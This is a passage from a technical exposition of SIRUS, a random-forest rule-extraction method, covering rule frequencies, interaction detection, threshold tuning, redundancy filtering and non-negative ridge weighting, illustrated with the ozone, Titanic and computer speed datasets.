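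Two-condition rules have a lower maximum frequency than one-condition rules. A tree can reach "temperature at least 65 and visibility below 150" by cutting on temperature first, which 29 percent of trees do. The next node must then have visibility in its subset, which happens a third of the time, so this order adds at most 0.097 to the rule's frequency. The reverse order starts with the visibility cut, which 4.8 percent of trees make, and adds at most 0.016. The rule's frequency of 0.063 is more than half of the possible 0.113, so comparing it only with the 0.29 at the top of the list would make it seem much weaker than it is.

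All these limits depend on mtry, so an analyst should check which value produced a published list before reading its frequencies this way, and should not compare frequencies from forests with different values. According to Behr and colleagues, if each node considers too few variables, the choice of variable is almost random, and how often variables appear together carries no information about the response. If each node considers too many, the trees are nearly alike, and frequent appearance no longer distinguishes interactions from other sets of variables. For their method to find interactions among several variables, mtry must remain a fixed fraction of p as p grows, as it does with the default of one third.

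### Two variables with the same information

Correlated variables make a rule's frequency harder to interpret. Suppose a thermometer reading provides the best first cut whenever a root considers it. With nine variables and mtry at 3, its rule has a frequency of 0.33. If a second thermometer a few metres away adds a near-duplicate tenth variable and mtry stays at 3, the root considers at least one of the two in 53 percent of trees. If they share these trees equally, each one's rule has a frequency of 0.27.

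The random subsets limit the loss in frequency because both thermometers appear in the same subset only 7 percent of the time, so they rarely compete for the same cut. If every node considered all the variables, the duplicate would halve the rule's frequency, from 1 to 0.5. The loss still grows with the number of copies. With ten near-identical thermometers and the eight other variables, mtry would be 6, and each thermometer's rule would have a frequency of only 0.10, even though practically every tree would cut on one of them.

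A single near-copy can be enough to make SIRUS drop a rule near the threshold. If a rule with a frequency of 0.050 lost a fifth of it, as in the first example, the rule and its near-copy would each have a frequency of 0.040. With a threshold of 0.045, SIRUS would drop both, although 8 percent of the trees contained one or the other. If both stayed above the threshold, the list would contain the same pattern twice, because the redundancy filter removes only rules that are exact linear combinations of other rules.

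Bénard and colleagues tested SIRUS after adding three randomly shuffled copies of each variable, which hardly affected its performance on most of the eight datasets. However, shuffling destroys a variable's relation to the response, so the copies could not replace the originals in the trees. The test shows that SIRUS can ignore irrelevant variables, but not how it handles redundant ones.

### Patterns that a greedy tree cannot find

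A rule may also be missing because the greedy search that grows the trees fails to find it. Suppose Y follows an exclusive-or pattern: it is 10 when two variables, X1 and X2, are both low or both high, and 0 when one is low and the other high. If all four combinations are equally common, Y has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25. Cutting X1 in the middle leaves the same mean and variance on each side, so it does not reduce the variance, and neither does cutting X2. But after a cut on X1, cutting X2 on each side would remove all the variance. The greedy search evaluates one cut at a time, so it does not favor the first cut, even though that cut is needed to find the pattern.

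Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests* for a general class of "pure" interactions, in which neither variable has any effect by itself. If no earlier split on the path to a node used either variable, a cut on one of them leaves the expected response the same on both sides.

This is a serious problem for SIRUS, because its trees have only two levels and would need both to capture the interaction. Suppose there are nine variables, and the seven other than X1 and X2 each have some effect. With mtry at 3, every subset includes at least one of those seven, so with enough data no root would cut on X1 or X2, and the frequency of the correct rules would be zero.

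The result is hardly better if the other seven variables are pure noise. If the root then picks one of the 81 possible cuts at random, it makes the right cut on X1 with probability 1/81, and the next node considers X2 with probability 1/3. Counting both orders, each of the four correct rules has a frequency of about 0.008. An average meaningless first cut has a frequency of 0.012, so the correct rules would rank below such cuts.

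Blum and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses. They simulated 500 cases in which the response was 10(X1 − 0.5)(X2 − 0.5) plus four other variables and noise, and tuned every method as well as possible. Random forests had a mean squared error of 0.518. Interaction Forests, which can cut on two variables at once, had an error of 0.151. Random Split Random Forests, which try several pairs of successive cuts, the first of them random, and keep the best pair, had an error of 0.195.

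Even with a million cases, a random forest had a larger error than either alternative had with 5,000. Smaller values of mtry, which force some cuts onto X1 and X2, helped in some settings, but in this one the forest worked best when every node considered all the variables.

With many variables, a greedy tree is very unlikely to find the pattern by chance. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (2024) gives a bound for the exclusive-or of two variables among d two-valued ones. A greedy tree grown on n cases splits on either relevant variable along the path to any given case with probability at most 2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1). With 1,000 cases and 1,000 variables, the bound is 2.4 percent.

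Perfectly pure interactions are probably uncommon in real data. Blum and colleagues describe the independence they assume as an extreme scenario, although forests also did poorly in their simulations with correlated variables. Even so, while a rule's high frequency is evidence for a pattern, its absence is only weak evidence against one, particularly if the pattern involves two variables that each have little effect alone.

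### Stability selection

Statisticians used selection frequencies before SIRUS. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) introduced the method of that name, in which an analyst draws many random subsamples, each with half of the cases, and runs a variable-selection method such as the lasso on each one. About 100 subsamples are enough in practice. The analyst then keeps the variables selected in a large share of the subsamples, with a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9. The choice of cutoff within that range makes little difference.

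In one experiment, Meinshausen and Bühlmann took the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium, shuffled the values of all but six genes, and used the data to predict how much vitamin B2 the bacterium produced. The lasso, tuned by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out. When they also varied the lasso's penalty at random from gene to gene, all six ranked above every shuffled gene. They compare this extra randomness to that of a random forest.

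Stability selection has something that SIRUS lacks, a bound on the number of mistakes. If π is the cutoff, p the number of variables and q the average number that the method selects per subsample, then

expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p)

With 1,000 variables, a cutoff of 0.9 and 28 selections per subsample, the bound is 0.98 false selections. The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the selection of irrelevant variables is exchangeable, which roughly means that each is equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than they would like, but the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

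The bound does not apply to SIRUS frequencies. It requires a cutoff above 0.5, whereas the ozone list includes rules with frequencies as low as 0.039. The two frequencies also count different things. One lasso run can select dozens of variables, so an important variable can have a frequency near 1, while a two-level tree contains at most six paths. A closer equivalent would be to run all of SIRUS on many subsamples and count how often each rule makes the final list. Even then, exchangeability would be doubtful, since a cut next to a real threshold is much more likely to appear than a cut on an irrelevant variable.

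Later work dropped the distinction between true and false variables. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) argues that even a precise definition of "signal" and "noise" does not help explain how stability selection behaves. It instead bounds the number of variables with a low selection probability that the method keeps. SIRUS is also safest to read this way, as a method whose threshold separates paths that the forest finds often from paths that it finds rarely.

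Meinshausen and Bühlmann also suggest treating several related variables as a set and counting how often the method selects at least one of them, which would help with duplicate variables. In the example with two thermometers, this would recover the 8 percent that the separate counts don't show. SIRUS does not group rules in this way. Such details matter because the success of stability selection depends on how well it ranks the variables, as *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasises.

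### Signed iterative random forests

Kumbier, Basu and colleagues (2018), in *Refining interaction search through signed iterative Random Forests*, count paths in a forest, as SIRUS does. They reduce each path to a "signed interaction", which records the variables and the split directions but not the cut points. For example, {−2, 3} stands for a low value of variable 2 and a high value of variable 3. Two paths that differ only in cutting a variable at 64.7 or 65.3 therefore count as the same, with no need for a grid of cut points.

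The method grows a series of forests, and each one considers a variable more often if it was important in the previous one. This focuses the paths on useful variables, so the trees can be deep and the interactions can involve three or more variables. The method's measure of frequency, prevalence, also differs from that of SIRUS. Among the cases that a tree assigns to a given class, prevalence is the share whose path contains the interaction, averaged over the trees. A path therefore counts for more if it covers more cases.

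Kumbier and colleagues also compare each prevalence with simple baselines. One is the prevalence expected if one variable appeared on paths independently of the others. This comparison is useful because two variables can often occur together just because each is common. They repeat the analysis on many bootstrap samples and discard interactions that fail to beat the baselines in at least half of them. SIRUS has no such check, so a frequent two-condition rule may describe two separate effects.

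In a test on 7,809 stretches of fruit-fly DNA, the method searched for combinations of proteins that mark regions controlling gene activity. It recovered 15 of 20 pairs that an earlier version had reported. It also found a three-protein interaction, one of the few confirmed by experiment in the fly embryo.

A signed interaction does not include the threshold that separates high values from low ones. Bénard and colleagues object that this makes the results difficult to act on, because an engineer who learns that a sensor reading should be low still needs to know what value to keep it below.

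## What keeps the list short?

The frequency threshold, p0, removes most of the thousands of rules in a SIRUS forest. A limit on tree depth excludes long rules, and a filter removes redundant rules from those that remain. On the computer speed data, a threshold of 0.072 left 17 rules, and the filter reduced them to nine.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising p0 shortens the list. Useful values are small because no one-condition rule can occur in more than about a third of the trees. Bénard and colleagues used 0.04 for the semiconductor data.

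An analyst can also ask for a fixed number of rules instead of setting a threshold, but chance may then decide which of two rules with nearly equal frequencies takes the last place on the list. The developer of a Python port of the software by Bénard and colleagues ran both versions on the same ozone data, asking each for ten rules. The two lists shared nine rules and differed in the tenth, where the competing rules had frequencies of 0.048 and 0.043.

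To tune p0 for regression, Bénard and colleagues first restrict it to values that give between 1 and 25 rules. They admit that the upper limit is arbitrary and describe it as a safeguard against lists too long to interpret. They then run a ten-fold cross-validation, growing one forest for each fold. That forest serves for every threshold, because the filter works down the rules in order of frequency, so lowering p0 only adds rules at the bottom of the list. Each threshold gets two scores, the unexplained variance u and the average stability s between folds. The best threshold is the one with the smallest distance to an ideal point:

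distance = √(u² + (0.9 − s)²)

The ideal point has no unexplained variance and a stability of 90 percent. Bénard and colleagues chose 90 percent because they had rarely seen higher stability, whereas the error can get arbitrarily close to zero. Because the random division into folds affects the result, they repeat the whole cross-validation ten times and use the median of the ten best thresholds. R Documentation's *Estimate p0* lists the same settings as the software's defaults: ten folds, ten repetitions and at most 25 rules.

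On the Housing data, the tuned list of six rules has an unexplained variance of 0.30 and a stability of 0.82, so its distance is √(0.09 + 0.0064), or 0.31. With about 50 rules, the unexplained variance falls to 0.20, but the stability of such long lists drops to around 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.45. Tuning by this criterion would therefore still give six rules even if the grid allowed 50. Part of SIRUS's poor accuracy on these data comes from deliberately giving up accuracy for stability, and an analyst who cared only about prediction would choose a longer list.

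The criterion weights stability and accuracy equally, as Bénard and colleagues say, but it squares each score's distance from its target, so a small change matters more for the score that is further away. On the computer data, where u is 0.29 and s is 0.86, a small reduction in error counts about seven times as much as an equal gain in stability. On the ozone data, where u is 0.32 and s is 0.62, the two count almost equally. No theory determines how much accuracy a given amount of stability is worth, so the formula is a convention.

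To tune the threshold p0 in the classification version of SIRUS, Bénard and colleagues find the value with the lowest cross-validated error, treat every model within two standard deviations of that error as equally good, and choose the one with the fewest rules. The standard deviation is that of the error averaged over the cross-validation repetitions, so the band is narrow and the list is shortened only while accuracy barely drops. This procedure does not consider stability directly.

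Classification lists are longer, with a median of 16 rules across 19 datasets, compared with about nine across the eight regression datasets. The limit of 25 rules rarely matters in regression, where the longest tuned list had 12. In classification, four datasets had average lengths of 23 or 24, so the arbitrary limit probably shortened some of those lists.

Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that a method that favours frequent rules may omit rarer structures in the forest. Lowering the frequency threshold p0 can bring some of them back, but only along with every more frequent rule.

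### Why the trees have only two levels

SIRUS grows trees of depth two, so no rule has more than two conditions, but this limit shortens the list less than one might expect. When Bénard and colleagues let the trees grow fully, the selected rules still almost always had one or two conditions, and only very rarely three. They explain this by how quickly the number of possible rules grows with the number of conditions. With 100 variables and ten quantiles, there are about 1,000 possible cuts, each with two sides, which makes 2,000 conditions. The two sides of a first cut give the same rule, so there are 1,000 distinct one-condition rules. There are millions of pairs of conditions and almost ten billion triples.

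These figures are rough, because deciles give nine cut points and the order of the conditions does not matter. Counted exactly, there are 900 rules with one condition, 1.6 million with two and 943 million with three, if each condition in a rule uses a different variable. A full three-level tree has only eight nodes with three conditions, so trees will rarely share one unless the pattern is very strong.

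Random variable selection limits how frequent a three-condition rule can be, even when the pattern is strong. In the ozone forest, 29 percent of the trees first cut temperature at 65°F, and the variable needed for each later cut is in the random subset only a third of the time. A three-condition rule that starts with this temperature cut can therefore have a frequency of at most 0.29 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.032, in that order of cuts, while the least frequent rule on the ozone list has a frequency of 0.039. Other orders of the same three cuts would add to the rule's frequency, but it would still need nearly ideal conditions to make the list.

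Since the threshold removes long rules anyway, growing shallow trees mainly saves computing time. Bénard and colleagues tested this by running the classification version with tree depths of one, two and three on 19 datasets. The table gives the error (1 − AUC) on six of them, chosen to show the range of results.

| Dataset | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilt | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
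| Authentification | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mushrooms | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Titanic | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Kr vs Kp | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Hepatitis | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

At depth three, rules with three conditions appeared in the lists for only four datasets, and they clearly improved accuracy on only one, Mushrooms, where the error was already tiny. Going from depth one to depth two mattered more, since two-condition rules appeared on all but two datasets and reduced the error on about half of them.

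In regression, Bénard and colleagues made the test more favourable to long rules by lowering the threshold until the lists had about 50 rules. Depth three still brought no overall benefit. The unexplained variance was slightly higher than at depth two on five of the eight datasets, the same on two, and lower only on the computer data, by 0.01.

These tests used rules chosen by frequency, which is biased against long rules. Deeper rules might still help a method that chooses rules by predictive fit, although Bénard and colleagues report that the papers introducing RuleFit and Node harvest also found a depth of two to be best.

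An independent experiment supports the view that limiting tree depth reduces accuracy only slightly, while limiting the number of rules reduces it much more. Huijzer, Blaauw and den Hartigh (2023), in *SIRUS.jl*, re-implemented SIRUS in the Julia language and compared it with other models, including XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. On the Boston Housing data, XGBoost, which can add up a large number of trees, explained 87 percent of the variance with unlimited depth and 86 percent with depth two. The original SIRUS, limited to depth two and ten rules, explained 63 percent, and the Julia version 61 percent.

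### What the Titanic list loses at depth one

The Titanic data record whether 887 passengers survived, along with their sex, class, fare and family aboard. At depth two, SIRUS gives seven rules. At depth one, Bénard and colleagues obtained only two:

- If the passenger is male, the survival rate is 19 percent, else 74 percent.
- If the passenger travelled in first or second class, it is 56 percent, else 24 percent.

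The classification version predicts by averaging the outputs of its rules. For a woman in first or second class, the short list predicts a survival chance of (74 + 56)/2, or 65 percent. The longer list has a rule for exactly this group, 95 percent of whom survived. Another rule in that list covers men in second or third class, 14 percent of whom survived.

The two-rule list cannot express such combinations. Moving from third class to a higher one raises its prediction by 16 percentage points for both men and women. A reader would learn that sex and class both mattered, but not that nearly all the women in the upper two classes survived.

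The short list also lacks two single-condition rules, one on fare and one on family aboard. A depth of one allows such rules. They are missing because the threshold is tuned again for each depth, and tuning without two-condition rules produced a shorter list.

### Removing rules that add nothing

A tree of depth two gives six rules, but at most three of them can add information to the regression that combines them. In the earlier example with invented ozone data, the four leaves are the cool and dry, cool and humid, warm and hazy, and warm and clear days. Each rule has a single value within each leaf, so four numbers describe a rule completely. The regression's intercept already accounts for one of these four dimensions, which leaves three for the rules.

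Three relations between the rules lead to the same count:

- A day is warm exactly when it is not cool.
- The cool days are the cool, dry days plus the cool, humid days.
- The warm days are the warm, hazy days plus the warm, clear days.

Each relation makes one of the six rules superfluous, and keeping all six would give the reader twice as many rules to study.

The filter goes through the rules from most to least frequent and removes any rule that is a linear combination of the intercept and the rules above it. Bénard and colleagues illustrate this with the computer speed data, and the table gives each rule's two mean speeds.

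| No. | Rule | If true | If false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maximum memory < 32,000 | 61 | 408 | Kept |
| 2 | Maximum memory ≥ 32,000 | 408 | 61 | Same as 1 |
| 3 | Minimum memory < 8,000 | 62 | 386 | Kept |
| 4 | Minimum memory ≥ 8,000 | 386 | 62 | Same as 3 |
| 5 | Cache < 64 | 56 | 334 | Kept |
| 6 | Cache ≥ 64 | 334 | 56 | Same as 5 |
| 7 | Maximum memory ≥ 32,000 and cache ≥ 64 | 517 | 67 | Kept |
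| 8 | Minimum channels < 8 | 50 | 312 | Kept |
| 9 | Minimum channels ≥ 8 | 312 | 50 | Same as 8 |
| 10 | Cycle time < 50 | 335 | 58 | Kept |
| 11 | Cycle time ≥ 50 | 58 | 335 | Same as 10 |
| 12 | Maximum memory ≥ 32,000 and cache < 64 | 192 | 102 | Follows from 1 and 7 |
| 13 | Maximum memory < 32,000 and minimum channels ≥ 8 | 157 | 100 | Kept |
| 14 | Maximum memory ≥ 32,000 and minimum channels ≥ 12 | 554 | 73 | Kept |
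| 15 | Maximum memory ≥ 32,000 and minimum channels < 12 | 252 | 96 | Follows from 1 and 14 |
| 16 | Minimum memory ≥ 8,000 and minimum channels ≥ 12 | 586 | 76 | Kept |
| 17 | Minimum memory ≥ 8,000 and minimum channels < 12 | 236 | 94 | Follows from 3 and 16 |

(The published table has "<" in the memory condition of rule 14. This must be a misprint, because rule 15 follows from rules 1 and 14 only if the sign is "≥".)

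Five of the eight removed rules are mirror images of a one-condition rule. The other three have two conditions, and rule 12 shows how the dependence works. The computers with large memory are those with a large cache plus those with a small one, so rules 1 and 7 together determine rule 12. Solving for the coefficients gives

rule 12 = 99.6 + 0.259 × rule 1 − 0.2 × rule 7

For a computer with large memory and a small cache, rule 1 gives 408 and rule 7 gives 67. The formula then gives 99.6 + 105.7 − 13.4, which rounds to 192, the output of rule 12. For every other computer it gives 102. Bénard and colleagues write rule 12 as a combination of rules 1, 5 and 7 without a constant, but these three rules cannot reproduce it without one. Once the constant is included, rule 5 is unnecessary. The Python port's documentation correctly includes the constant in the criterion.

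Rule 13 stays in the list because the rule for small memory and fewer than eight channels did not pass the threshold. Without that rule, no combination of the others reproduces Rule 13.

### Why the less frequent rule goes

Because of the relation between rules 1, 7 and 12, the filter could remove any one of them, and a regression with unconstrained weights would predict equally well whichever one was removed. SIRUS keeps the more frequent rules because they are more likely to pass the threshold again on new data, which makes the list more stable.

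Rule 7 separates computers with a mean speed of 517 from others with a mean of 67, while rule 12 separates a mean of 192 from one of 102. Bénard and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the wider gap gives rule 7 a larger reduction in variance and therefore a higher frequency.

The mechanism is somewhat less direct. A tree that cuts memory first and then cache contains both rules, so their frequencies can differ only because of trees that cut cache first. In those trees, rule 7 appears if the next cut splits the large-cache computers at a memory of 32,000, and rule 12 appears if it splits the small-cache computers there. The memory cut is likely to be chosen more often in the large-cache group, because it separates much faster computers from the rest of that group.

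When two such partners have nearly equal frequencies, their order can change from one sample to the next. The list would then contain a different rule even though it could express the same patterns, and the stability measure would count the change as a disagreement.

### Similar rules that the filter keeps

The filter shortens lists by about half. Bénard and colleagues report that 50 selected paths typically become about 25 rules, and the computer data showed a similar reduction, from 17 to nine. But the filter compares only the rules' definitions, not the cases they select in the data, so much repetition can remain.

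Five of the nine rules for the computers have a single condition. Each of the five separates a slow majority, with a mean speed between 50 and 62, from a fast minority, with a mean between 312 and 408. These rules use different measurements, but they mostly reflect the same fact, that large, well-equipped computers are faster.

The semiconductor list has an even clearer case. One of its six rules gives a failure rate of 5.39 percent for 1,410 items with a low reading on sensor 349 and 17.8 percent for the other 157. Another gives the same rates and group sizes for sensor 206. The two rules probably pick out the same or nearly the same items, so the list may contain only five distinct patterns. An engineer might still want to know about both sensors, since either could point to the cause of the failures.

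## How are the rules weighted and combined?

Once the filter has done its work, SIRUS has a list of about ten rules, and each gives its own estimate for a new case. For classification, it simply averages these estimates. Regression needs more than that, and in the classification paper Bénard and colleagues named the combining step as the main challenge for a regression version, because it has to estimate a number accurately without hurting stability. Their answer was a weighted sum:

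prediction(x) = β₀ + Σ β_P · g_P(x)

As before, g_P(x) is the output of the rule with path P, β_P is its weight, and β₀ is the intercept. SIRUS chooses the intercept and the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − β₀ − Σ β_P · g_P(Xᵢ))² + λ Σ β_P², with every β_P ≥ 0

The first term is the mean squared error on the n training cases, and the second is the ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares with no negative weights allowed. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and every prediction approaches the mean response, because the penalty does not apply to the intercept. SIRUS sets λ by cross-validation. The Python port of the software by Bénard and colleagues follows the original in using ten folds and trying 100 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

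### Two days in Los Angeles

The published ozone list has eleven rules and an intercept of −7.8. An invented hot day has a temperature of 75°F, visibility of 100 miles and a 500-millibar height of 5850. Its inversion base (the bottom of a layer of warmer air that traps pollution beneath it) is at 2000 feet and has a temperature reading of 200. An invented cold day has a temperature of 55°F, visibility of 200 miles and a 500-millibar height of 5700, and its inversion base is at 4000 feet with a temperature reading of 100.

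| Rule | Weight | Output, hot day | Weight × output | Output, cold day | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature < 65 | 0.12 | 19 | 2.28 | 7 | 0.84 |
| Inversion base temperature < 189 | 0.07 | 18 | 1.26 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Temperature ≥ 65 and visibility < 150 | 0.31 | 20 | 6.20 | 7 | 2.17 |
| 500-millibar height < 5840 | 0.072 | 20 | 1.44 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Inversion base height < 2110 | 0.14 | 16 | 2.24 | 7 | 0.98 |
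| Inversion base height < 2960 | 0.10 | 15 | 1.50 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Temperature ≥ 65 and inversion base height < 2110 | 0.16 | 21 | 3.36 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Visibility < 150 | 0.18 | 14 | 2.52 | 7 | 1.26 |
| Temperature < 65 and inversion base temperature < 120 | 0.15 | 15 | 2.25 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Temperature < 70 | 0.14 | 20 | 2.80 | 8 | 1.12 |
| Inversion base temperature < 227 | 0.21 | 9 | 1.89 | 9 | 1.89 |
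| Sum | 1.652 | | 27.74 | | 12.10 |
| Sum plus intercept | | | 19.9 | | 4.3 |

The cold day gets the lower output from every rule, so 4.3 is the lowest prediction the list can make. The highest is 22.7, for a day like the hot one but with an inversion base temperature of at least 227.

R Documentation's *Ozone readings in Los Angeles with incomplete cases removed* prints four of the 330 days, all cool, with ozone levels of 3, 5, 5 and 1. For these days, the published list predicts 5.2, 9.2, 9.2 and 5.6. Four days are too few to judge the overall fit, but the last day's recorded level is below the lowest value the list can predict.

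The rule list was almost certainly fitted to raw ozone concentrations, so its weights add and subtract ozone directly. Bénard and colleagues describe the response as the logarithm of the daily maximum ozone concentration, but their list has a mean of 12 and outputs between 5 and 22. If 12 were a natural logarithm, the concentration would be about 163,000. The recorded values are small whole numbers, and the notes to another copy of the data, *ozone*, include an instruction to log-transform the response, so the stored values must be raw.

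### Where the intercept comes from

An intercept of −7.8 looks odd for a quantity that cannot be negative, but it follows from two facts.

The first is that the two means of every rule, weighted by their numbers of cases, average to the mean response Ȳ.

The second is that the penalty does not touch the intercept. If the predictions were too low by 1 on average, raising β₀ by 1 would reduce the squared error at no cost. At the minimum, therefore, the average prediction equals the average response:

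Ȳ = β₀ + Σ β_P · Ȳ, which gives β₀ = Ȳ · (1 − Σ β_P)

In the ozone list, the weights sum to 1.652 and the mean is 12, so the intercept should be 12 × (1 − 1.652), or −7.8, which matches the published value. The same identity gives a list's total weight from its intercept. The Python port, refitted to the ozone data, has an intercept of −7.3, so its weights must sum to about 1.61.

Putting the formula for β₀ back into the model gives a more readable version:

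prediction(x) = Ȳ + Σ β_P · (g_P(x) − Ȳ)

The prediction starts at the mean, and each rule raises or lowers it by the rule's weight times the difference between its output and the mean. For the hot day, the prediction starts at 12. The rule for warm days with low visibility has an output of 20, which is 8 above the mean, and a weight of 0.31, so it raises the prediction by 2.5. The last rule has an output of 9 and lowers the prediction by 0.6. Together, the eleven rules raise it by 7.9. A printed list would be easier to follow if it gave the mean and these changes instead of the intercept, which does not correspond to any day.

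### Averaging against weighting

A plain average is the same model with an intercept of zero and a weight of 1/11 on each rule. It gives 17.0 for the hot day and 7.4 for the cold one, compared with 19.9 and 4.3 with the fitted weights.

Averaging pulls predictions towards the mean because each rule divides the days into two groups, usually large ones. One rule, for example, outputs 19 for every day of at least 65°F, whether mild or very hot. For this list, the average of the eleven outputs always lies between 7.4 and 18.2. The fitted weights sum to 1.65 instead of 1, which increases the predictions' distance from the mean by about two thirds.

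On these two days, the stretch accounts for nearly all of the difference. Eleven equal weights of 0.15, with the matching intercept, would give 20.3 and 4.3. The individual weights matter more when the rules disagree. On a 75°F day with visibility of 200 miles, a 500-millibar height of 5900, and an inversion base at 5000 feet with a temperature reading of 230, the published weights give 13.1 and equal weights give 14.6.

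This also helps explain why averaging is good enough for classification. In regression, weighting mainly stretches the predictions away from the mean. That does not change their order, so it does not change the AUC, which measures only ranking.

The seven-rule list ranks passengers better than the two-rule list in the previous section, but its averages can be far off as probabilities. In the Titanic data, 95 percent of women in first or second class survived. For a woman in this group who paid more than £10.50 and had no parents or children aboard, the seven rules output 74, 56, 95, 50, 35, 64 and 72 percent. These average 64 percent, slightly below the 65 percent from the two-rule list. The seven-rule list's predictions for all passengers fall between 22 and 66 percent.

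In an appendix to the classification paper, Bénard and colleagues replaced the average with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the outcome as a weighted sum of the rule outputs. They compared the errors of the two methods on the German credit data over a range of thresholds, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated 30 times. The regression was slightly more accurate, but they kept the average because the regression takes more computation and adds coefficients that can be hard to interpret, some of them possibly negative. They also write that a linear model can significantly reduce stability, but the test did not measure stability. The result supports the claim that weights add little to the ranking, though only on one dataset.

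Averaging is easier to reproduce because it has nothing to tune. When the developer of the Python port compared it with the R package, both selected the same ten rules on two classification datasets, and their predictions agreed to within rounding error. On the ozone data and a second regression dataset, where the lists differed in one rule of ten, the predictions had correlations of 0.995 and 0.992. The developer attributes the small differences to the choice of λ, because each program splits the data into folds at random, but the differing rule must have contributed too.

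### Why ridge and not the lasso

The rules on a SIRUS list overlap heavily because they use the same few variables. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, works poorly when rules overlap this much.

Suppose two rules have a correlation of 0.99, so they agree on almost every case, and both rules and the response are scaled to have a variance of 1. In one sample, the first rule has a correlation of 0.60 with the response and the second has 0.59. In a second sample, the two correlations are reversed by chance. The table shows the weights on the two rules under four methods.

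| Method | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.80 and −0.20 | −0.20 and 0.80 |
| Least squares, no negative weights | 0.60 and 0 | 0 and 0.60 |
| Lasso, penalty 0.2 | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.1 | 0.33 and 0.24 | 0.24 and 0.33 |

The lasso keeps one rule in the first sample and the other in the second, so the two lists have no rules in common although the data hardly changed. This happens because, if the two rules need a total weight of 0.5, the lasso penalty is 0.5 however they divide it, and a tiny advantage in fit determines which rule is kept. The ridge penalty is 0.25 if one rule takes all the weight and 0.125 if they share it equally, so ridge favours sharing. Both rules stay on the list in both samples, and only their weights change.

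Predictions would barely differ between the samples under any of these methods, since the two rules agree on nearly all cases. The problem with the lasso is that it makes the list people read unstable. Bénard and colleagues consider it the main reason for the instability of RuleFit, which uses the lasso to combine its rules. SIRUS does not need the lasso for its usual purpose of shortening a model, because the frequency threshold has already shortened the list. It can therefore use ridge without ending up with thousands of rules.

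Ridge weights still vary from sample to sample, by about 0.09 in this example. The stability figures for SIRUS do not reflect this variation because they count only the rules that two lists share. A list with a stability of 0.80 may therefore have weights much less reproducible than its rules.

### Why no weight may be negative

In the first row of the table, least squares gives one of the two rules a negative weight, even though both have a strong positive correlation with the response. The rules differ on only a few cases, so adding one and subtracting a little of the other lets least squares adjust its predictions for exactly those cases, and it will fit noise there.

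A negative weight reverses the meaning of a rule. The ozone list has a rule that gives 8 for days below 70°F and 20 for the rest. With a weight of −0.2, this rule would raise the prediction for a cold day by −0.2 × (8 − 12) = 0.8. The reader would see a rule that links cold days with low ozone, while the model used it to raise the prediction on those days. Bénard and colleagues write that such behaviour drastically undermines interpretability, and they require every weight to be at least zero, as Node harvest does.

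Requiring non-negative weights can set a weight to exactly zero, which the ridge penalty alone practically never does. In the example above, a ridge fit with λ below about 0.007 would give the weaker rule a negative weight, so the constraint holds it at zero. Bénard and colleagues drop such rules from the final list, so an analyst who asks for ten rules may get fewer.

This is a second round of selection, and it depends on predictive fit. Frequency decides which rules enter the regression, but if λ is very small, the constraint can pick one of two near-copies much as the lasso would. The second row of the table shows the extreme case. Cross-validation chooses λ based on predictive error, not stability, so λ may be too small to keep both rules. How well ridge protects against arbitrary selection therefore depends on λ.

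Requiring nonnegative weights can also reduce accuracy, because the remaining rules may be unable to replace one that the redundancy filter removed. In the computer speed data, the filter removed rule 12, which equals a constant plus 0.259 times rule 1 minus 0.2 times rule 7. If the best model gave rule 12 a weight of 1, the shortened list would have to add 0.259 to the weight of rule 1 and subtract 0.2 from that of rule 7. The constraint allows this only if rule 7 already has a weight of at least 0.2.

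The loss is probably small here, since rule 7 has a wide gap between its two outputs and is likely to have a substantial weight. But the comparisons by Bénard and colleagues do not include SIRUS without the constraint, so the constraint's effect on accuracy remains unknown.

### How to read a weight

The third rule of the ozone list, for warm days with low visibility, has the largest weight despite its low frequency. Bénard and colleagues explain that it reduces the variance of the response more than the first two rules do, and the printed numbers support this. The variance a rule explains by itself is the distance from its inside mean to the overall mean, multiplied by the distance from its else value to the overall mean. This is 8 × 5 = 40 for the third rule, which has outputs of 20 and 7 around a mean of 12, compared with 35 and 30 for the first two.

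Rules that explain more variance by themselves do not always have larger weights. The rule "visibility below 150" explains the least variance by itself, about 10, but has the third-largest weight, 0.18. The rule for warm days with a low inversion base explains 36 but has a weight of 0.16. A weight reflects what a rule adds when all the others are already in the model, so a weak rule that carries separate information can add more than a stronger rule that overlaps with others.

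A rule can move the prediction by its weight times the gap between its two outputs, so the weight alone does not measure its effect. The low-visibility rule has a gap of 7 and can change the prediction by 0.18 × 7, or 1.3, which ties it for seventh place by this measure. The third rule in the list can change it by 0.31 × 13, or 4.0. Because the ridge penalty applies only to the weights, a rule with a wide gap incurs a smaller penalty than a rule with a narrow gap and the same effect.

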